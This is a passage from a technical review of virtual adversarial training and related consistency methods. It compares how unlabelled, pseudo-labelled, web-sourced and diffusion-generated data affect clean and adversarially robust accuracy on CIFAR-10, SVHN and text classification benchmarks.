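The adapted VAT gained about 6.5 points over label-only training on CIFAR-10, while Zhai and colleagues' one-step model had almost no robustness. The difference probably comes from the labelled images. Uesato and colleagues say that their method differs from the adapted VAT mainly in using ten search steps for the penalty, which implies that the adapted VAT kept a ten-step adversarial loss on the labelled images. Zhai and colleagues used one step for every image. The gain therefore shows that a one-step penalty can improve adversarial training, but not that VAT alone makes a model robust.

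Carmon and colleagues tested a VAT-like method with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels and 500,000 extra unlabelled images. It applies the TRADES loss to the labelled images and only the smoothness penalty to the unlabelled ones. They compared it with robust self-training, in which an ordinary model with 96.0% clean accuracy gave the unlabelled images fixed pseudo-labels and the robust model trained on all the images with the TRADES loss. The objectives differ only in that robust self-training adds the ordinary loss against the pseudo-labels for the unlabelled images.

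| Model | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, labelled images only | 55.4% | 84.9% |
| VAT-like method | 56.5% | 83.2% |
| Robust self-training | 62.5% | 89.7% |
| Ordinary self-training | 0% | 96.4% |

The TRADES row comes from the somewhat larger model that Zhang, Yu and colleagues released. Carmon and colleagues' best attempt to reproduce it on the network in the other rows reached 54.1%. On that network, the VAT-like method therefore gained about 2.4 points from half a million extra images, and robust self-training gained about 8.4. The last row shows that the extra images give no protection unless training also includes perturbed copies.

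All these figures predate AutoAttack. The TRADES model scored 55.4% against Carmon and colleagues' attack and 52.58% against MultiTargeted, so the other robust accuracies are probably too high as well. Robust self-training has a large enough lead that it would probably stay ahead under a stronger attack, but the VAT-like method might lose its 1.1-point lead over the released TRADES model.

On SVHN, Carmon and colleagues could also measure how much the missing labels reduced robust accuracy. With 73,000 labelled images, robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 was 75.3%. Adding 531,000 unlabelled images raised it to 86.0%, and giving those images their true labels raised it only slightly further, to 86.4%.

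### Does the number of labels explain the difference?

A smoothness penalty on unlabelled images gained 12.9 points for Uesato and colleagues, who had 4,000 labels, and between one and three points for Carmon and colleagues, who had 50,000. The number of labels may explain the gap, but the studies differ in much else, including the attack, the network, the labelled loss and the source of the unlabelled images. They also use the name VAT differently. Carmon and colleagues' VAT-like method searches in ten steps, so it corresponds to the method that beat VAT in Uesato and colleagues' test.

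The table compares the CIFAR-10 results with those of Zhai and colleagues. "Moving target" means that the model's current prediction is the only target for unlabelled images. The last column shows results with fixed pseudo-labels added.

| Study | Labelled | Unlabelled | Attack steps | Labels only | Moving target | With fixed pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | 4,000 | 32,000 | 20 | 32.5% | about 45% | 54.1% |
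| Zhai and colleagues | 5,000 | 45,000 | 7 | 30.5% | 33.5% | – |
| Zhai and colleagues | 10,000 | 40,000 | 7 | 37.5% | 42.5% | – |
| Carmon and colleagues | 50,000 | 500,000 | 40 | 55.4% | 56.5% | 62.5% |

In Zhai and colleagues' set-up, the robust accuracy of label-only training rises from 30.5% with 5,000 labels to 50.0% with 50,000, so a method that uses unlabelled images has more room to improve on it when labels are few. But the middle rows don't fit the idea that a moving target helps most when labels are scarce. It gained only 3.0 points with 5,000 labels, far less than the 12.9 points that Uesato and colleagues got with 4,000, and it gained 5.0 points with 10,000. Details of the training recipe can have effects of this size. Uesato and colleagues found that a shorter learning-rate schedule alone raised the robust accuracy of ordinary adversarial training by about three points.

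With fixed pseudo-labels, robust accuracy depends much less on the number of labels. Carmon and colleagues kept the total number of images constant and removed labels. With 8,000 labels the model was about as robust as the TRADES model trained on all 50,000, and with 2,000 it was about two points worse. They had used all the CIFAR-10 labels to select the 500,000 images, so this test is slightly too favourable. Uesato and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 54.1% with 4,000 labels, 51.9% with 2,000 and 47.7% with 1,000, compared with 55.5% when all 36,000 images were labelled.

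So the number of labels does much to explain the size of the gain over label-only training, but not why fixed pseudo-labels beat a moving target, since they did so on CIFAR-10 with both 4,000 and 50,000 labels.

### Why fixed pseudo-labels do better

Carmon and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the pseudo-labels were accurate and so gave the robust model a direct signal about the class. The other is that a robust model never reaches high clean accuracy, so its own predictions are poor targets. Their results are consistent with both. The ordinary model that made the pseudo-labels misclassified 4% of the test images, while the VAT-like model misclassified 17% and had to learn from its own predictions throughout training.

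A moving target also preserves the model's uncertainty. If the model gives a picture an 80% chance of being a cat, the penalty trains it to give the altered copy 80% too, whereas a pseudo-label trains it towards 100% on both. Uesato and colleagues observed a related effect on the training images, where robust accuracy reached nearly 100% by the end of training with fixed targets alone. With the moving-target penalty it stayed below 80%, so the penalty regularised the model much more strongly.

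The advantage of fixed targets depends on the dataset and the number of unlabelled images. In Uesato and colleagues' tests, fixed and moving targets performed similarly on SVHN, and on CIFAR-10 when there were few unlabelled images. Combining them worked best. Robust self-training also combines them, because its TRADES penalty still compares the model's current predictions at two points.

### Adding entropy minimisation

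If a moving target fails because it is too uncertain, entropy minimisation should help, as it did for clean accuracy. Carmon and colleagues added entropy minimisation to their VAT-like method on a smaller network.

| Weight of the entropy term | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No unlabelled images | 52.1% | 81.3% |
| 0 | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| 0.1 | 52.9% | 77.9% |
| 0.6 | 43.4% | 60.0% |
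| 3.0 | 15.4% | 19.1% |

Matching VAT's original recipe would require a weight of 6, twice the largest value in the table. Carmon and colleagues don't explain the collapse. The entropy term may have made the model certain of its early predictions, when a robust model is still often wrong. The model could then have drifted towards giving most images the same one or two classes, which would fit a clean accuracy of 19.1% when guessing gives 10%.

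When random noise replaced the worst-case search, the same term did not cause this kind of damage. It improved robustness to large perturbations but reduced robustness to small ones.

### Random noise with a guarantee

RPT-style training can make a model robust if the noise is very large and the model also uses noise at test time. Carmon and colleagues tested this with stability training, which replaces the search in the TRADES penalty with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.25 on every pixel value. For a CIFAR-10 image, this noise has a typical Euclidean length of about 14, while the longest change an attacker can make within 8/255 in the maximum norm has a length of 1.7.

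In randomised smoothing, the classifier takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image at test time. If one class wins by a large enough margin, a theorem by Cohen and others guarantees that no change below a certain Euclidean length can alter the result. Carmon and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance that a guarantee was wrong. Unlike robust accuracy under PGD, the resulting certified accuracy can't fall when someone invents a better attack.

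For perturbations of up to 2/255 in the maximum norm, the guaranteed accuracy rose from 58.6% with the labelled images alone to 63.8% with robust self-training on the 500,000 extra images. The VAT-like method gained much less. These perturbations are only a quarter as large as those in the PGD tests, and the clean accuracy was 80.7%, nine points below that of the model trained with worst-case perturbations.

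A further test compares a consistency penalty with plain data augmentation. Cohen and others had used noisy copies of the images as augmentation, training the model to give each copy its true label. Carmon and colleagues kept the network and training settings but instead penalised differences between the predictions for the clean and noisy images. Clean accuracy fell by about 3 points, but guaranteed accuracy against perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.5 rose by 13 points. Every image had a label, so the gain comes from the penalty and not from unlabelled data.

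### Data augmentation in robust training

Strong augmentation gave much lower clean error than VAT, but in 2019 it did little for robustness. Carmon and colleagues added Cutout and AutoAugment to adversarial training on the 50,000 labelled images. Cutout blanks out a random square, and AutoAugment applies image operations chosen by an automatic search.

| Training | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
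|---|---|---|
| Shifts and mirroring only | 47.5% | 84.8% |
| With Cutout | 51.2% | 85.8% |
| With AutoAugment | 47.4% | 84.5% |
| Robust self-training | 62.5% | 89.7% |

The order is reversed in ordinary training, where AutoAugment gives the same network a clean accuracy of 97.4% and self-training with the 500,000 images gives 96.4%. Neither augmentation scheme visibly changed the guaranteed accuracy of the models trained with noise.

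Much of this result reflects overfitting. Without unlabelled images, robust accuracy on test images fell towards the end of training while clean accuracy kept rising. Cutout reduced this effect, but AutoAugment did not. With the TRADES training settings, choosing the model when its robust accuracy on validation images peaked gave 54.1%, more than Cutout achieved. The table doesn't show whether augmentation would still help if training stopped at the right time, and it tests augmentation only on labelled images.

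Uesato and colleagues combined their method with UDA, a consistency method that uses strong augmentation on unlabelled images, and saw no significant improvement in robust accuracy. They describe this test as much less careful than their main experiments.

### The price in clean accuracy

Multi-step methods improve robustness but lower clean accuracy, even when every image has a label. In the 2026 tests by Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, the 18-layer network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.75% after ordinary training, 82.00% after PGD training and 79.62% after TRADES. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 74.61%, 54.50% and 53.56%.

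Accurate pseudo-labels reduce the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. Carmon and colleagues' ordinary model had 96.0% clean accuracy. TRADES, which used no unlabelled images, scored 11.1 points lower, while robust self-training, which used pseudo-labels, scored 6.3 points lower. Their VAT-like method scored 12.8 points lower, slightly worse than TRADES.

With few labels, the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness is larger. In the re-test by Oliver and colleagues, VAT reached a clean accuracy of about 86% with 4,000 labels. Zhai and colleagues' seven-step method reached 60% with 5,000 labels, on a larger network, and classified only a third of attacked images correctly. A user who doesn't expect attacks would lose about 25 points of accuracy by choosing the seven-step method.

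Robust self-training makes this choice less stark, because any method can be used to train the ordinary model in its first step. With few labels, Carmon and colleagues' robust model had slightly higher clean accuracy than the model that made its pseudo-labels. They trained that model on the labelled images alone, and they expect significantly better results from a semi-supervised method. VAT could be that method, since the pseudo-labels only have to be accurate on unaltered images.

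## Experiments that vary the unlabelled points: amount, relevance and origin

Benchmarks that hide most of a dataset's labels give every method ideal unlabelled data, because each unlabelled picture belongs to one of the classes and comes from the same source as the test pictures. Pictures gathered from the web have neither advantage. A few experiments change one property of the unlabelled points and keep the rest of the training fixed. The results differ sharply between clean error and robust accuracy.

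### Unlabelled pictures from the wrong classes

Oliver and colleagues trained networks to classify the six animal classes of CIFAR-10, with 400 labels per class. The unlabelled pictures came from four classes, and the researchers varied how many of those were animals, from all four to none. When none were, the unlabelled pictures showed only aeroplanes, cars, ships and lorries.

The class mismatch hurt every semi-supervised method the researchers tested, including VAT. Adding unlabelled pictures from the wrong classes could even produce a higher error than training on the 2,400 labels alone. The researchers kept the settings they had tuned for matching classes, and note that retuning might have narrowed the gap. A user with enough validation labels could avoid this harm by setting the weight of VAT's penalty to zero, as Grandvalet and Bengio's cross-validation did for the entropy term when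 the clusters didn't match the classes. But a user with few labels may not notice the problem.

The form of VAT's penalty may explain the harm. In the two-input logistic example, a point with a 50% prediction received 25 times the penalty of a point with a 99% prediction. Suppose that 80% of the unlabelled pictures are animals that the network classifies with 99% confidence, and 20% are lorries on which it is undecided. The lorries then account for about 86% of the penalty, and training moves the boundaries between cats and dogs to reduce it. Entropy minimisation would add to the damage by training the network to classify each lorry confidently as some animal. Networks are often confident about unfamiliar pictures, though, so the lorries' real share may be much smaller.

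### How much clean error falls with more unlabelled pictures

SVHN comes with an extra set of 531,131 house-number images, which allowed Oliver and colleagues to vary the amount of unlabelled data without changing the classes. With 1,000 labels, the error generally fell as they added unlabelled images, then levelled off for all methods at about 80,000. Pseudo-labelling and the Π model, but not VAT, seemed to get slightly worse beyond that point. VAT was also steady when they varied the number of labels on SVHN, while the Π model did increasingly worse as labels became scarce.

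The cluster assumption predicts a plateau, because once there are enough unlabelled points to locate the clusters, adding more can't reveal which digit each cluster represents. The tuning could also explain the plateau. The researchers chose their settings with about 65,000 unlabelled pictures and kept them throughout, and the curve flattened close to that amount. Retuning at each size might therefore give a higher plateau.

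### The same pictures help robustness more than clean accuracy

Carmon and colleagues also measured clean and certified accuracy in their test with the same extra house-number images, where pseudo-labels gave nearly the same robust accuracy as true labels.

| SVHN training data | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, ε = 4/255 | Guaranteed accuracy, ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled | 96.6% | 75.3% | 65.0% |
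| With 531,000 pseudo-labelled | 97.1% | 86.0% | 69.7% |
| With 531,000 truly labelled | 98.2% | 86.4% | 70.0% |

The pictures without their labels gave about a third of the possible gain in clean accuracy and about 95% of the possible gain in robustness. This fits the theory that a large part of robust error does not depend on labels. The test was favourable, because the extra pictures are easier than the standard ones and only 1.6% of the pseudo-labels were wrong.

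On CIFAR-10 the researchers varied the amount of unlabelled data by drawing nested subsets from their 500,000 web pictures. With 100,000 pictures, robust self-training achieved about half the gain it achieved with 500,000. With 40,000 it did worse than the supervised TRADES model, which they attribute to training settings that didn't suit so few pictures. The curves mostly flattened for the larger subsets, even on a logarithmic scale, so another seven-point gain would probably need a very large amount of data. They are cautious about this trend because they hadn't tuned the training at each size and had limited the number of training steps to save computation.

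### Web pictures and the cost of going further down the ranking

Uesato and colleagues found that adding unlabelled images helped up to a point, after which results got worse instead of levelling off. They took images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection built from web searches, keeping those whose search words matched a CIFAR-10 class. They then ranked the images by how confidently a CIFAR-10 network classified them, and used the top 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 per class. The labelled set was all of CIFAR-10, and the network architecture was the same throughout.

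| Web pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust, 20-step attack | Robust, MultiTargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (TRADES) | 84.92% | 57.11% | 52.58% |
| 100,000 | 86.04% | 59.41% | 52.64% |
| 200,000 | 85.85% | 62.18% | 53.35% |
| 500,000 | 78.34% | 58.04% | 48.99% |

Adding the first 100,000 images raised accuracy by 2.3 points under the weaker attack and by almost nothing under the stronger one. With 500,000, both robust and clean accuracy fell, and the model was less robust than TRADES under the stronger attack. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of irrelevant images in the biggest set. Amount and relevance change together here, because each larger set includes lower-ranked images.

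The size of the network also limited the gain. Models trained on the larger sets had low robust accuracy even on their own training pictures, a sign that the network was too small. With the same 200,000 pictures, deepening the network from 34 to 106 layers raised robust accuracy under the stronger attack from 53.35% to 56.30%, four times the gain from adding the pictures to the 34-layer network.

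Carmon and colleagues drew 500,000 pictures from the same collection and saw no such fall. Their filter was probably better, because they trained it on the CIFAR-10 pictures plus a million random web pictures labelled as an eleventh class, "none of these". A ten-class network has to place every picture in one of its classes, and may do so confidently even when the picture belongs to none. Half of each of their training batches was labelled, which also limits the harm that a bad web picture can do.

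A smaller experiment by Uesato and colleagues changes only the origin of the unlabelled images. With 4,000 labels and no unlabelled images, robust accuracy was 32.4%. Adding 32,000 unlabelled web images raised it to 48.6%, while adding 32,000 CIFAR-10 images without their labels instead raised it to 54.1%. The web images therefore gave about three quarters of the gain that the CIFAR-10 images gave.

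### Diluting the relevant pictures

To measure the effect of relevance, Carmon and colleagues kept the total at 500,000 unlabelled pictures and replaced a growing share of their filtered pictures with random ones from the web collection, which rarely show a CIFAR-10 class. They used a smaller network and compared it with one trained only on the labelled pictures.

Robust accuracy after adversarial training rose almost steadily with the share of relevant pictures. The gain was negligible when none were relevant, but accuracy did not fall. The gain was noticeable when half were relevant, and at about 80% the result was close to that of the undiluted set. The researchers estimated that only about 90 to 95% of the undiluted set was relevant, and many of its pictures classed as frogs or deer showed something else.

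The version of robust self-training that uses random noise instead of a worst-case search was more sensitive to relevance, and did worse than training without unlabelled data when 0% or 20% of the pictures were relevant. This is the nearest test of an RPT-style penalty on irrelevant data, but the pictures also carried pseudo-labels, so the penalty may not be the cause.

The 1/α² rule from the Gaussian model predicts that 500,000 pictures that are 80% relevant are as useful as 320,000 fully relevant ones. At 50% relevance, they are equivalent to 125,000, which would give a little over half the full gain on the CIFAR-10 amount curve. At 20%, they are equivalent to only 20,000. The experiment agrees with the general shape of this prediction, though real irrelevant pictures are not pure noise.

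### When the pseudo-labels are wrong

Uesato and colleagues also deliberately corrupted the pseudo-labels. They trained the ordinary network that supplies the labels on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, then trained the robust model on 4,000 other images with true labels and 16,000 with pseudo-labels. In one series of experiments, they changed a share of the pseudo-labels to random wrong classes. In another, they trained the labelling network on progressively fewer images, down to 500, which raised its error from 7% to 48%. The second kind of error is more realistic, because a weak network makes the same mistakes on similar images.

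Robust accuracy hardly changed until about 20% of the pseudo-labels were wrong. With nearly half of them wrong, it was still higher than that of the best model trained without unlabelled data, by 8.0 points when the errors were random and 6.3 points when they came from a weak network. Clean accuracy in ordinary training was much more sensitive to wrong pseudo-labels. When the errors came from a weak network, it fell by about 0.78 points for each additional percentage point of wrong pseudo-labels.

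The researchers attribute the difference to the smoothness term. An image with the wrong label is useless for learning classes, but the model's prediction should still stay constant around it. A VAT-style penalty with a moving target uses no pseudo-labels, so robust accuracy with this penalty was the same at every noise level.

By contrast, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019) argue in *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?* that poor pseudo-labels are the main obstacle. They trained a small network on 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and varied both the number of pseudo-labelled images and the share of pseudo-labels that were correct. Clean and robust accuracy both rose with that share, and the share mattered more as the number of pseudo-labelled images grew.

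In robust self-training, a network trained only on the labelled pictures supplies the pseudo-labels. With 4,000 labels, it was right on about 73% of CIFAR-10 pictures, and collecting more unlabelled pictures didn't improve it. Zhang and colleagues instead train two networks together, with a penalty when they disagree about an unlabelled picture. With this penalty alone, the two networks become nearly identical after about 350 passes through the data, and then neither can correct the other. To keep them different, each network also learns from one-step adversarial examples aimed at the other. The resulting pseudo-labels were 80% to 90% correct, and improved with more unlabelled pictures. On both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, models trained on them had higher clean accuracy than robust self-training, and higher robust accuracy under attacks of up to 20 steps.

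The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Zhang and colleagues' network trained only on labelled pictures was wrong on 27% of pictures, just outside the range in which Uesato and colleagues saw little effect, and joint training brought the error rate into that range. Zhang and colleagues also used up to 46,000 pseudo-labelled pictures with 4,000 labelled ones, so there were fewer true labels to offset the wrong pseudo-labels. Inaccurate pseudo-labels are still better than none, but accurate ones help more.

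### Points made from noise

Some researchers generate auxiliary points instead of collecting them. Paknezhad, Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adversarial Vulnerability with a Data Sparsity Hypothesis*, argue that models are fragile because most of the input space contains no training data, so nothing there prevents the decision boundary from running close to a class. To fill this space, they generate new points by adding Gaussian noise to each labelled image. They then penalise the slope of the model's output between each point, original or generated, and several random neighbours.

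The noise added to each pixel value has a standard deviation three times the average distance between two training images. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, a generated point therefore lies about 3 × √3,072 ≈ 166 times as far from its original as two training images typically lie from each other. VAT's auxiliary points, by contrast, stay within ε of real data.

The next table shows robust accuracy under PGD. The attack sizes are unusual, and the researchers count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, so the figures can't be compared with those of other studies.

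| Dataset | No defence | Noise points and slope penalty | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.02% | 4.11% | 43.82% | 55.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.49% | 43.60% | 2.30% | 58.46% |
| Imagenette | 0.01% | 0.55% | 67.22% | 67.68% |

On CIFAR-10, the noise points and the penalty seem to improve robustness a great deal, but they lower clean accuracy by seven points. The robustness gain has not been confirmed with an attack stronger than PGD, which can overstate robustness when used alone. On Imagenette, which has ten classes of larger photographs, the noise points and the penalty gave almost no protection by themselves and no measurable gain when added to adversarial training.

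Paknezhad and colleagues also compared sources of unlabelled points on CIFAR-10, with 128 to 512 labels per class and one unlabelled point per label. Noise points gave slightly lower robust accuracy than filtered web pictures or pictures made by strong augmentation. They conclude that noise is almost as effective as data that take more work to obtain. This conclusion applies to their slope penalty, which uses no pseudo-labels and therefore uses only a web picture's position in input space. In robust self-training, where relevant pictures also provide information about their class, random web pictures gave almost no benefit.

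### Points searched for beyond the neighbourhood

In *Semi-Supervised Learning with Variational Bayesian Inference and Maximum Uncertainty Regularization*, Do, Tran and Venkatesh (2021) use maximum uncertainty regularisation, which finds the point within a radius *r* of each picture where the model's prediction has the highest entropy. It then penalises the squared difference between the predictions at that point and at the original picture.

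VAT searches for the largest change in the prediction, so the point it selects can lie deep inside another class, where the model is confident again. In the logistic example, the point with a prediction of 0.8 is 0.44 from the boundary. If both methods can move it by up to 1, VAT moves it across the boundary to a prediction of 0.14, while maximising uncertainty moves it only to the boundary, where the prediction is 0.5.

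The search is also simpler than VAT's. Entropy normally has a non-zero gradient at the original picture, so one gradient gives a direction without power iteration. For logistic regression this gradient always points towards the boundary, which removes VAT's problem with the sign. But the one-step version moves the full distance *r*, and in the example it overshoots and lands exactly where VAT's worst point does. An iterative search can stop earlier.

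Do and colleagues added the penalty to existing consistency methods and measured clean error over three runs per setting. Adding it to Mean Teacher lowered the error on CIFAR-10 by 1.5 to 2.8 points with 1,000 to 4,000 labels. On SVHN the effect depended on the number of labels.

| SVHN labels | Π model | Π model with the penalty | Mean Teacher | Mean Teacher with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
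| 250 | 13.37% | 15.04% | 5.57% | 6.45% |
| 500 | 7.25% | 5.43% | 3.86% | 3.66% |
| 1,000 | 5.18% | 4.15% | 3.72% | 3.48% |

The drop in performance at 250 labels is within the variation between runs for Mean Teacher, but is probably real for the Π model. Do and colleagues suggest that a network trained on so few labels hasn't learned what distinguishes the classes, so the entropy gradient can point the wrong way. VAT's search also depends on the current model, so it could fail for the same reason. The penalty added little to a method that already trains on blends of real images, perhaps because the blends cover much the same space.

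### Pictures from diffusion models

The largest gains in robustness from generated points come from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into new images like those in their training set. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) trained a diffusion model on the CIFAR-10 training images alone and used 100 million of its images as extra data for robust training. Even unrealistic data drawn from a Gaussian improved robustness somewhat in their tests. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) repeated the approach with a newer generator that made more realistic images. Their model was more robust than any earlier one, including those trained with extra real images.

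| Year | Generated pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2024 model has the highest robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench. The rows don't isolate the effect of the number of images, because the networks and generators changed too. The 2023 model used half as many images as the 2021 model and did better, so image quality seems to matter at least as much as quantity.

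These methods still rely on the idea behind VAT. The 2021 and 2023 models were trained with the TRADES loss, and the generated images provided many more points at which to apply its smoothness penalty.

A generator trained on 50,000 pictures can improve a classifier trained on the same 50,000. The generator adds no new facts about the world, but its assumptions about which pictures are plausible seem to fill the gaps between the training pictures better than a classifier does alone.

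In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), who trained the top model, fitted scaling curves that level off at about 90% robust accuracy. They estimate that people would do no better, because some attacks within 8/255 change these tiny images so much that they no longer show the original class.

### With a small dataset and no extra data

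The diffusion results don't directly apply to someone who has only a few hundred labelled pictures, because the generators in those experiments were trained on 50,000. A generator trained on a few hundred might mostly reproduce its training pictures, which would give the classifier no new information. A generator trained on other data avoids this problem, but its pictures may be less relevant to the task. The dilution experiment suggests that robust training would tolerate a fifth of the pictures being off-topic, provided that the rest resemble the real task.

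Noise points cost almost nothing. Paknezhad and colleagues had in mind users who cannot easily afford more real data, since preparing and scanning a single sample of cancer tissue can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars. Their Imagenette result is a reason not to use noise as a substitute for adversarial training. Using points found by search to reduce clean error is risky at 25 labels per class, and strong augmentation is a safer first choice when the user knows which changes preserve the class.

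Which data to collect depends on the goal. For robustness, relevant unlabelled pictures are nearly as good as labelled ones, even when a mediocre network pseudo-labels them. For clean accuracy, extra labelled pictures help more than unlabelled ones. Oliver and colleagues advise using semi-supervised methods mainly when the labelled pictures are a random sample of the unlabelled pool and there are enough labels to measure validation error reliably. A few hundred labels are rarely enough for that.

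## Studies on text, biological signals and other data

VAT makes small changes to a model's input, but a word cannot change by a small amount. The raw input for a word is a long list with a 1 in the position for that word and 0 everywhere else, and adding a little to every entry gives an input that no text could produce. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, therefore perturbed the word embeddings instead. The first layer of a language model replaces each word with its embedding, a list of a few hundred learned numbers, which VAT can change by small amounts just as it changes pixel values.

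For images, VAT's penalty depends only on the function the network computes, but for text, VAT perturbs word embeddings, which the network learns. The network could therefore reduce the penalty without changing its predictions. If it made every embedding ten times as long and shrank the next layer's weights to match, a perturbation of length ε would have a tenth of the effect, and the penalty, which grows with the square of the perturbation, would fall about a hundredfold. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow prevented this by normalising the embeddings to mean zero and variance one, weighting each word by its frequency.

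*Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) proposed perturbing word embeddings only as a regulariser, not as a defence, because a perturbed embedding usually matches no word and an attacker who can only enter text has no access to the embedding layer. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) restricted the perturbations to directions that lead towards real words, so that a person can see which word substitution each one resembles.

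### Text classification

The classifier was an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time. The researchers first trained it to predict the next word in both labelled and unlabelled text, then trained it to classify. Because the baseline had already learned from the unlabelled text, it was stronger than the baselines in the early image tests. The table gives test errors.

| Task | Labelled texts | Unlabelled texts | Baseline | Adversarial training | VAT | Both |
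|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 25,000 | 50,000 | 7.39% | 6.21% | 5.91% | 6.09% |
| Product reviews (Elec) | 24,792 | 197,025 | 6.24% | 5.61% | 5.54% | 5.40% |
| News topics (RCV1) | 15,564 | 668,640 | 7.40% | 7.12% | 7.05% | 6.97% |
| Short film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 9,596 | 7.9 million | 17.9% | 16.8% | 19.1% | 16.6% |
| Encyclopedia categories (DBpedia) | 560,000 | none | 0.90% | 0.79% | 0.76% | – |

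VAT cut the error on IMDB by a fifth. Adversarial training, which uses only the labelled reviews, achieved four fifths of that reduction. The unlabelled reviews helped mainly late in training, when adversarial training began to overfit even in resisting perturbations and VAT did not.

On Rotten Tomatoes, VAT did worse than the baseline. Each training step used 64 labelled sentences and 512 for the penalty, and the researchers suspect that the penalty overwhelmed the labelled loss, so that the model learned to be consistent at the expense of accuracy. They tuned ε and the dropout rate but not the weight of the penalty, and tuning that might have fixed the problem. The unlabelled texts were Amazon reviews, which come from a different source than the test sentences, and this may also have contributed. Adding the adversarial loss on the labelled sentences gave the best Rotten Tomatoes result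 in the comparison, which fits the first explanation.

On IMDB, replacing VAT's direction with random noise gave an error of 6.78%, which achieved about two fifths of VAT's gain. That is surprisingly good, because the embeddings of an average review contain about 61,000 numbers and a two-class model has only one sensitive direction in that space. The paper describes tuning ε only for the adversarial methods, so the noise may not have been the best size. On DBpedia, where every text had a label, random noise gave an error of 0.85%.

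VAT also changed which words had similar embeddings. Next-word prediction training places "good" and "bad" close together because they fit the same sentences. "Bad" was the third-nearest word to "good" in the baseline and the sixth-nearest with random noise on the labelled reviews. After VAT it was the 21st, while words such as "decent" and "great" stayed near. The VAT penalty pushes "good" and "bad" apart because a small shift that turns "good" into "bad" would reverse the prediction.

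### Fine-tuning pretrained language models

From 2019, the usual way to build a text classifier was to fine-tune a large pretrained model, which means briefly continuing its training on labelled examples of one task. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) perturbed the embeddings during fine-tuning, using adversarial training with the true labels. Their method raised the overall test score on GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base and from 88.5 to 88.8 for the larger RoBERTa.

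Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, used VAT's penalty with the KL divergence summed in both directions and a maximum-norm bound on the perturbation. They added a second penalty for predictions that drift away from those made with a running average of the model's recent weights. On RoBERTa, SMART scored higher than FreeLB on six of eight GLUE tasks. The largest gap was on RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Plain fine-tuning reached 86.6%, FreeLB 88.1% and SMART 92.0%.

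To see which part mattered, Jiang and colleagues removed one term at a time on BERT-base.

| Task | Training examples | Plain fine-tuning | SMART | Without the VAT penalty | Without the drift term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 393,000 | 84.5 | 85.6 | 84.8 | 85.4 |
| QNLI | 108,000 | 91.1 | 91.7 | 91.3 | 91.6 |
| SST | 67,000 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 89.0 | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.2 |
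| RTE | 2,500 | 63.5 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 71.2 |

On RTE, SMART gained 7.7 points over plain fine-tuning, yet removing either term lowered the score by at most 0.4. Perhaps each term alone produces nearly the whole gain, which is plausible because both penalise changes in the model's predictions. Or the gain may come from something else in the SMART training set-up that both reduced versions kept. The ablation doesn't show which explanation is right, because no run kept the set-up and dropped both terms. Across the five tasks, removing the VAT penalty lowered scores by 0.2 to 0.8 points.

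As with images, transfer from related tasks mattered far more when labels were few. With 549 labelled sentence pairs from SNLI, another dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, plain BERT reached 52.5%. A version first trained on several other language tasks reached 82.1%, and adding SMART raised this to 82.7%.

*Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020) applied VAT during pretraining, in a method called ALUM. In pretraining, the model predicts hidden words, and the label is the word in the original text. That label is noisy because several words often fit. "She drank a cup of ___" could end in "tea" or "coffee", and adversarial training would push the model towards whichever one the writer used. VAT only penalises changes in the prediction when the input is perturbed, so the prediction can stay split between the two. In the ALUM experiments, VAT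 worked better than adversarial training, especially where labels might be noisy, and pretraining benefited from a larger penalty weight (10, against 1 in fine-tuning). According to *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (2021), extra pretraining with ALUM raised RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI by 0.7 points, while the same extra pretraining without it gave no improvement.

### Random noise in place of the search

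The strongest challenge to these methods came from R3F, a simpler method introduced in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020). R3F keeps a SMART-like penalty on the divergence between clean and noisy predictions, but it adds normal or uniform noise to the embeddings instead of searching for an adversarial direction. It is therefore RPT applied to text. It did about as well as SMART and FreeLB on standard tasks without the extra backpropagation.

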